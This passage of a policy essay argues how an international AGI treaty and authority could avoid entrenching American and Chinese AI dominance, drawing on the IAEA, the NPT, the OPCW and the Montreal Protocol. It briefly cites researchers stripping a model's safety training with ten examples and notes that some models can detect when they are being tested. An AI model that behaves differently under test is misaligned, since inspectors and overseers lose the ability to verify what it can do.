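But downloading a model does not give a government the ability to build the next one. That ability depends mainly on chips, power and engineers, and the chips are becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 per cent in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one. The entrenchment argument is mainly about the production of advanced AI, which is concentrating even as its use spreads.

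The ranking below the top two could still change quickly. Europe 2031 forecasts that European AI computing will grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031. France's projected 37 per cent share would be nearly 8 gigawatts, about four times the 2026 total for all of Europe. A board that fixed its membership in 2026 could badly underrepresent France five years later.

Recalculating the seats on a schedule is the obvious remedy, but it doesn't help much if the states that would lose votes can reject the result. The International Monetary Fund reviews its members' financial quotas, which determine most of their votes, at least every five years. Any change to the quotas needs 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States, with about 16 per cent, can block one. Governments agreed in 2010 to shift votes towards emerging economies, but the change took effect only in January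 2016, after the US Congress had approved it.

The US House of Representatives has a better rule, though a domestic one. A 1929 law made the redistribution of House seats among the states automatic after each census. Congress had failed to redistribute them after the 1920 census, partly because rural members resisted the shift towards the cities. An AGI authority could likewise write a formula into its founding treaty and let its statisticians apply it every three years without a vote.

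If such a formula counted declared computing power, states would have a reason to declare all their chips, which would help the inspectors. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million top-chip equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, and its median estimate is about a third of China's total. But the formula would also reward states for building more data centres, which is an odd incentive if the authority's purpose is to slow development. Capping the number of chips that count could avoid this.

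Elections can also keep technically advanced states from treating their seats as permanent. As a rule, 16 of the 41 seats on the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) go to the states with the most significant chemical industries in their regions, but the OPCW's full membership elects all 41 members. Russia, which had once declared the world's largest stock of chemical weapons, failed to win re-election in November 2023, though it kept its designated seat at the IAEA.

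### What AI-lacking states would give up

If inspections were allocated in proportion to computing power, the burden would fall mostly on the AI-possessing states. The United States would receive about 72% of inspection days, China 10% and all other countries 18%. Nuclear inspections fall mostly on non-nuclear-weapon states, because the IAEA selects very few facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states.

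The number of sites to inspect would be manageable. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power at 86 sites. Only three of the world's sixty or so largest AI data centres were in China, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). Inspectors would need a size threshold, though, because the United States alone has 5,427 data centres of all kinds, by Stanford HAI's count.

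This difference from the nuclear system weakens the complaint about inspection, but not the complaint about renunciation. A country with no large data centre would see few inspectors, but a treaty that barred newcomers would still take away its right to build one. The NPT's non-nuclear-weapon states both gave up the option of nuclear weapons and accepted inspection. Under an AI treaty modelled on the NPT, those two burdens could fall on different states. For example, inspectors could visit data centres in Virginia while Kenya lost the right to build a large one.

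The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests how to avoid a permanent upper tier. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compares five security agreements, describes the convention's ban as binding on all 193 members. States that had chemical weapons had to declare them, destroy them under inspection and pay for the inspectors. The United States and Russia both missed the 2012 deadline, but the convention gave them no right to keep any weapons, so the delay put them in breach and gave them no special status.

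For AI, the same principle would mean that no one could train a model above the limit. The draft halt treaty includes this ban but lets states keep models built earlier. Matching the chemical rule exactly would require the leaders to delete those models. They would probably refuse, and deletion would be hard to verify because one hidden copy could restore a model. It would be easier to let everyone use the existing models on the same terms, so that the earlier training runs gave their owners no exclusive benefit.

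Equality between the parties also seems to help inspection. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 arms control agreements from a database at Uppsala University on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores combine six features, including the number of inspection tools, the depth of access, the inspectors' independence and whether a state could delay or refuse a visit.

| Agreement | Score |
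|---|---|
| START I (US and Soviet missiles and bombers) | 58.69 |
| New START (its successor) | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty (US and Soviet medium-range missiles) | 53.74 |
| 2015 nuclear deal with Iran | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty (observation flights) | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |

Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but with many exceptions. Wan and colleagues conclude that political symmetry produced the strictest inspections, because the two superpowers could make equal demands on each other. That fits the three American-Soviet and American-Russian treaties but not the Iran deal, under which inspectors examined only Iran. Strict inspection therefore seems possible either between equals or when several great powers press one weaker state. A state without AI would have reason to fear the second arrangement.

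The scores have other limits. Wan and colleagues produced them at a two-day research event in April 2026 and chose how much weight to give each feature. The scores also describe treaty texts more than what inspectors later managed to do. None of the six features covers the inspected state's power to contest a finding, so an agreement could score highly while giving an accused state no effective way to answer.

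*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues at the same event, examined who does the inspecting under 99 inspection mechanisms in the same 31 agreements. In two-party agreements, the parties inspected each other under 58 of the 61 mechanisms. International bodies did the inspecting under only 21 per cent of all the mechanisms, but under nine of the 13 that allowed inspectors to investigate a suspected breach. With only 13 cases the pattern is tentative, but it makes sense, because an accused state can more easily accept a visit from an international inspector than from the rival that accused it. AI-lacking states therefore have good reason to prefer an international inspectorate to one that the United States and China staff.

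### A lead that feeds on itself

The argument's strength depends partly on whether a lead in AGI would grow. A nuclear arsenal doesn't help a country design a better one, and its value levels off, because a country that can destroy an attacker's main cities gains much less from its thousandth warhead than from its first hundred. Latecomers such as India and Pakistan could therefore get much of the older nuclear powers' deterrence with far smaller arsenals.

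AI could be different, because AI systems already do some of the research that produces their successors. A better model could speed up development of the next one, earn more money for chips and widen the gap. Whether this happens depends on bottlenecks such as chips, electricity and the time experiments take, which could slow the leader as well as its rivals.

A simple calculation shows why a steady gap in months could be misleading. Let *D* be the time in which AI capability doubles, on some agreed scale, and *L* the follower's lag. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

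2^(*L*/*D*)

If capability doubles every six months, the leader is about 1.6 times as capable as a country four months behind. If AI research sped up until capability doubled every month, the same lag would make the leader 16 times as capable. These doubling times are only illustrations, but they show that a country could stay four months behind and still fall much further behind in capability.

The evidence so far is mixed. Open-weight models have stayed only months behind the leading models, which doesn't look like a runaway lead. But that lag measures only models that companies have released, and America's growing share of computing power points towards a widening gap. Money may widen it too, since Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

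If leads do compound, the most dangerous design is one that bars newcomers but lets the leaders continue, as the NPT did. A halt for everyone would at least freeze the gap, and an inspectorate without a ban would leave others free to try to close it. Temporary privileges would also be less safe, because a ten-year privilege could produce a permanent lead long before it expired.

### Promises that suppliers can withdraw

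States without advanced AI would want something in return for agreeing not to develop it, probably money, chips or access to other countries' models. Some of these are easier to take back than nuclear assistance was, because an AI company can cut off a whole country's access to its online models in minutes, while a nuclear supplier cannot easily remove a working reactor.

Open-weight models are the main exception. Once a government has downloaded one, nobody can switch it off from abroad. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) judges a possible IAEA-like body largely by whether it would protect this kind of access. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that poorer countries need open models because they cannot train their own. A survey Gomes cites found that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the processors needed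 for AI. The United States and China together have 49 such regions, and all other countries combined have 52.

Gomes also thinks restriction can make AI less safe. People who cannot get a model legally may use smuggled chips or unmonitored copies, out of inspectors' sight. Gomes would let the models circulate and put the controls in the chips instead. A tamper-resistant processor would record large training runs, confirm that the most powerful models were running only on approved machines, and report at intervals. Regional bodies such as the African Union or Mercosur would check the records, to avoid a system "that the Global South can use but cannot govern".

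The weakness of open models is that anyone can use them. In an experiment Gomes cites, researchers removed a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. They did this to a closed commercial model as well as an open one, so keeping a model closed isn't a complete defence. But a company can stop offering customers the tools to retrain its closed model, whereas nobody can recall downloaded weights. Chip controls would take years to spread, since existing chips would keep running without them. Open release makes a promise of access more reliable, but it would be reckless for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

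The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out ozone-destroying chemicals, has a fund that offers a way to enforce a promise of money. It pays developing countries' extra costs of switching to safer chemicals. Its executive committee has seven members from developed countries and seven from developing ones. If they cannot agree, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group, so neither donors nor recipients can control the money alone.

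Another clause makes the bargain conditional. A developing country that cannot meet its targets because the money or technology did not arrive can notify the treaty's secretariat. The other parties then cannot start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met and considered the matter. The NPT has no comparable clause allowing a non-nuclear-weapon state to suspend inspections on the grounds that the five nuclear-weapon states have failed to disarm.

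An AGI treaty could copy both rules by giving states that lack AI half the votes on a fund and delaying penalties against a state that had not received promised help. Suspending the treaty's limits would be unwise, since a missed payment would then permit a dangerous training run. It would be better to penalize the side that broke the promise, for example by suspending its votes on the fund.

Developing countries won those terms partly because they could have damaged the ozone layer by making the chemicals themselves. China and India joined the protocol only after governments agreed in 1990 to set up the fund. Few states that lack AI could similarly threaten to build AGI. Their bargaining power comes from smaller things, such as minerals, markets, data centre sites and willingness to stop chip smuggling.

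### Rules with an end date

The NPT and the IAEA Statute differ most in their amendment rules, and the IAEA's experience shows that removing vetoes does not ensure reform. IAEA members approved a larger Board in 1999, but too few have ratified the change for it to take effect. An AGI authority's founding treaty could instead make its unequal provisions expire unless members agreed to renew them.

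Gomes proposes such sunset clauses for chip controls, with periodic reauthorisation. But when an entire treaty expires, its protections can end along with the privileges it grants. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues warned that New START and its inspections would lapse in 2026 without new negotiations, and the treaty did lapse. Russia had already stopped allowing inspections, so the end date gave neither side enough reason to compromise.

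The NPT also began with an end date, but its rules let a majority of the parties remove it permanently in a single decision, as they did in 1995.

Both problems have fairly simple solutions. Only the reserved seats, vetoes and exemptions should expire, while inspections and safety limits continue. Renewing them should require a majority of the AI-lacking states as well as of the whole membership, much as decisions of the Montreal fund require majorities of both developed and developing countries. If the parties could not agree on renewal, the reserved seats would become elected ones.

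Shared consent could also be built into the hardware. Gomes discusses chips that would accept certain commands only if several parties had signed them cryptographically, much as some nuclear weapons take more than one authorised person to arm. A treaty could require signatures from both possessors and non-possessors before anyone tightened the limits or shut down a data centre. This would prevent one government from changing the rules secretly. But chip design and production are so concentrated that other states would need to be sure the manufacturer had left itself no way to bypass the signature requirement.

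### The gap without an authority

Entrenchment is a reason to reject an authority only if the alternative is more equal, which it doesn't currently appear to be. The United States can widen or narrow other countries' access to chips through its export rules, and those countries have no vote. In January 2025, for example, it issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers and capped the computing power some could buy, then withdrew it in May.

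Many people in leading states also want a larger gap. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition* that AI infrastructure will shape the balance of power and that democracies have little time to pull ahead. States outside the coalition that lack AI would have less say over this strategy than elected members of the IAEA Board have over the Board's decisions.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) offers the most direct comparison. It rates six governance arrangements as strong, adequate, strained or failing on standards drawn from political theory. One standard is the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of non-domination. People are dominated if someone can interfere in their lives at will and they have no effective way to challenge it.

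| | IAEA safeguards | AI companies' voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Adequate | Failing |
| Accountability | Strong | Failing |
| Ability to correct what is governed | Strained | Strained |
| Non-domination | Strained | Failing |
| Decisions at the right level | Strong | Strained |
| Resilience | Adequate | Failing |

Rost rates the IAEA "strained" on non-domination because non-nuclear-weapon states have little control over enforcement, which the five permanent members of the Security Council can block. That rating seems fair, since elected members of the Board have real votes, which alone would have been enough to report Iran to the Council in 2006. By the same standard, the companies' commitments are failing, because the people affected cannot challenge a decision to release a model and a company can revise its commitments without asking anyone.

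Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one person's judgements of six cases, and another reader might rate several of them a step higher or lower. Rost also gives a reason an AI authority could perform worse than the IAEA. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure uranium, whereas AI testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Some models can also detect when they are being tested.

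This matters less for a treaty that limits computing power, because chips and data centres are physical, than for promises about a model's capabilities, which inspectors would struggle to check even with full access. AI-lacking states would be safer relying on rules about hardware than on a possessor's assurance that its latest system is harmless.

### Why the leaders might refuse

Each of these remedies takes something from the states whose participation the authority most needs. An authority with perfectly equal rules would have almost nothing to inspect if the United States and China refused to join. Wasil and colleagues found that security agreements often give extra influence to states with advanced capabilities while also balancing regional representation, and they expect an AI body to face the same trade-off.

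The Seabed Authority shows how concessions can fail. Governments changed the mining rules and reserved a seat for the United States, but the country still stayed out. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under American law for seabed mining in international waters, bypassing the Authority.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a more hopeful case, because it gave the great powers no exemption and they joined anyway. It restricted trade in some chemicals with countries that stayed out, so American chemical companies wanted the United States to ratify. But the United States had already decided to destroy its ageing chemical weapons, whereas an AI treaty would require it to limit a technology on which its companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

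Gomes thinks the leaders would join out of self-interest, because companies prefer one international standard to dozens of conflicting ones. Forty-two American states introduced AI bills in 2025. The wish to avoid conflicting rules could persuade a chip-maker to accept a common technical standard, but it is a weak reason for a government to share control over AGI. Fear of each other's systems, or of losing control of their own, would be a stronger motive for the United States and China, but it would lead more naturally to a deal between the two of them than to one that gave Brazil or Kenya a vote.

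AI-lacking states should therefore be selective about what they demand. The leaders could accept a seat formula that adjusts automatically, because they would lose nothing by it while they stayed ahead. Special privileges that expire would be harder to win, and immediate equality in votes and duties would be harder still. Above all, AI-lacking states should refuse a permanent ban on newcomers that leaves the leaders free to continue. If a lead in AGI compounds, reforms to the voting rules might come too late to help the states that had accepted such a ban.
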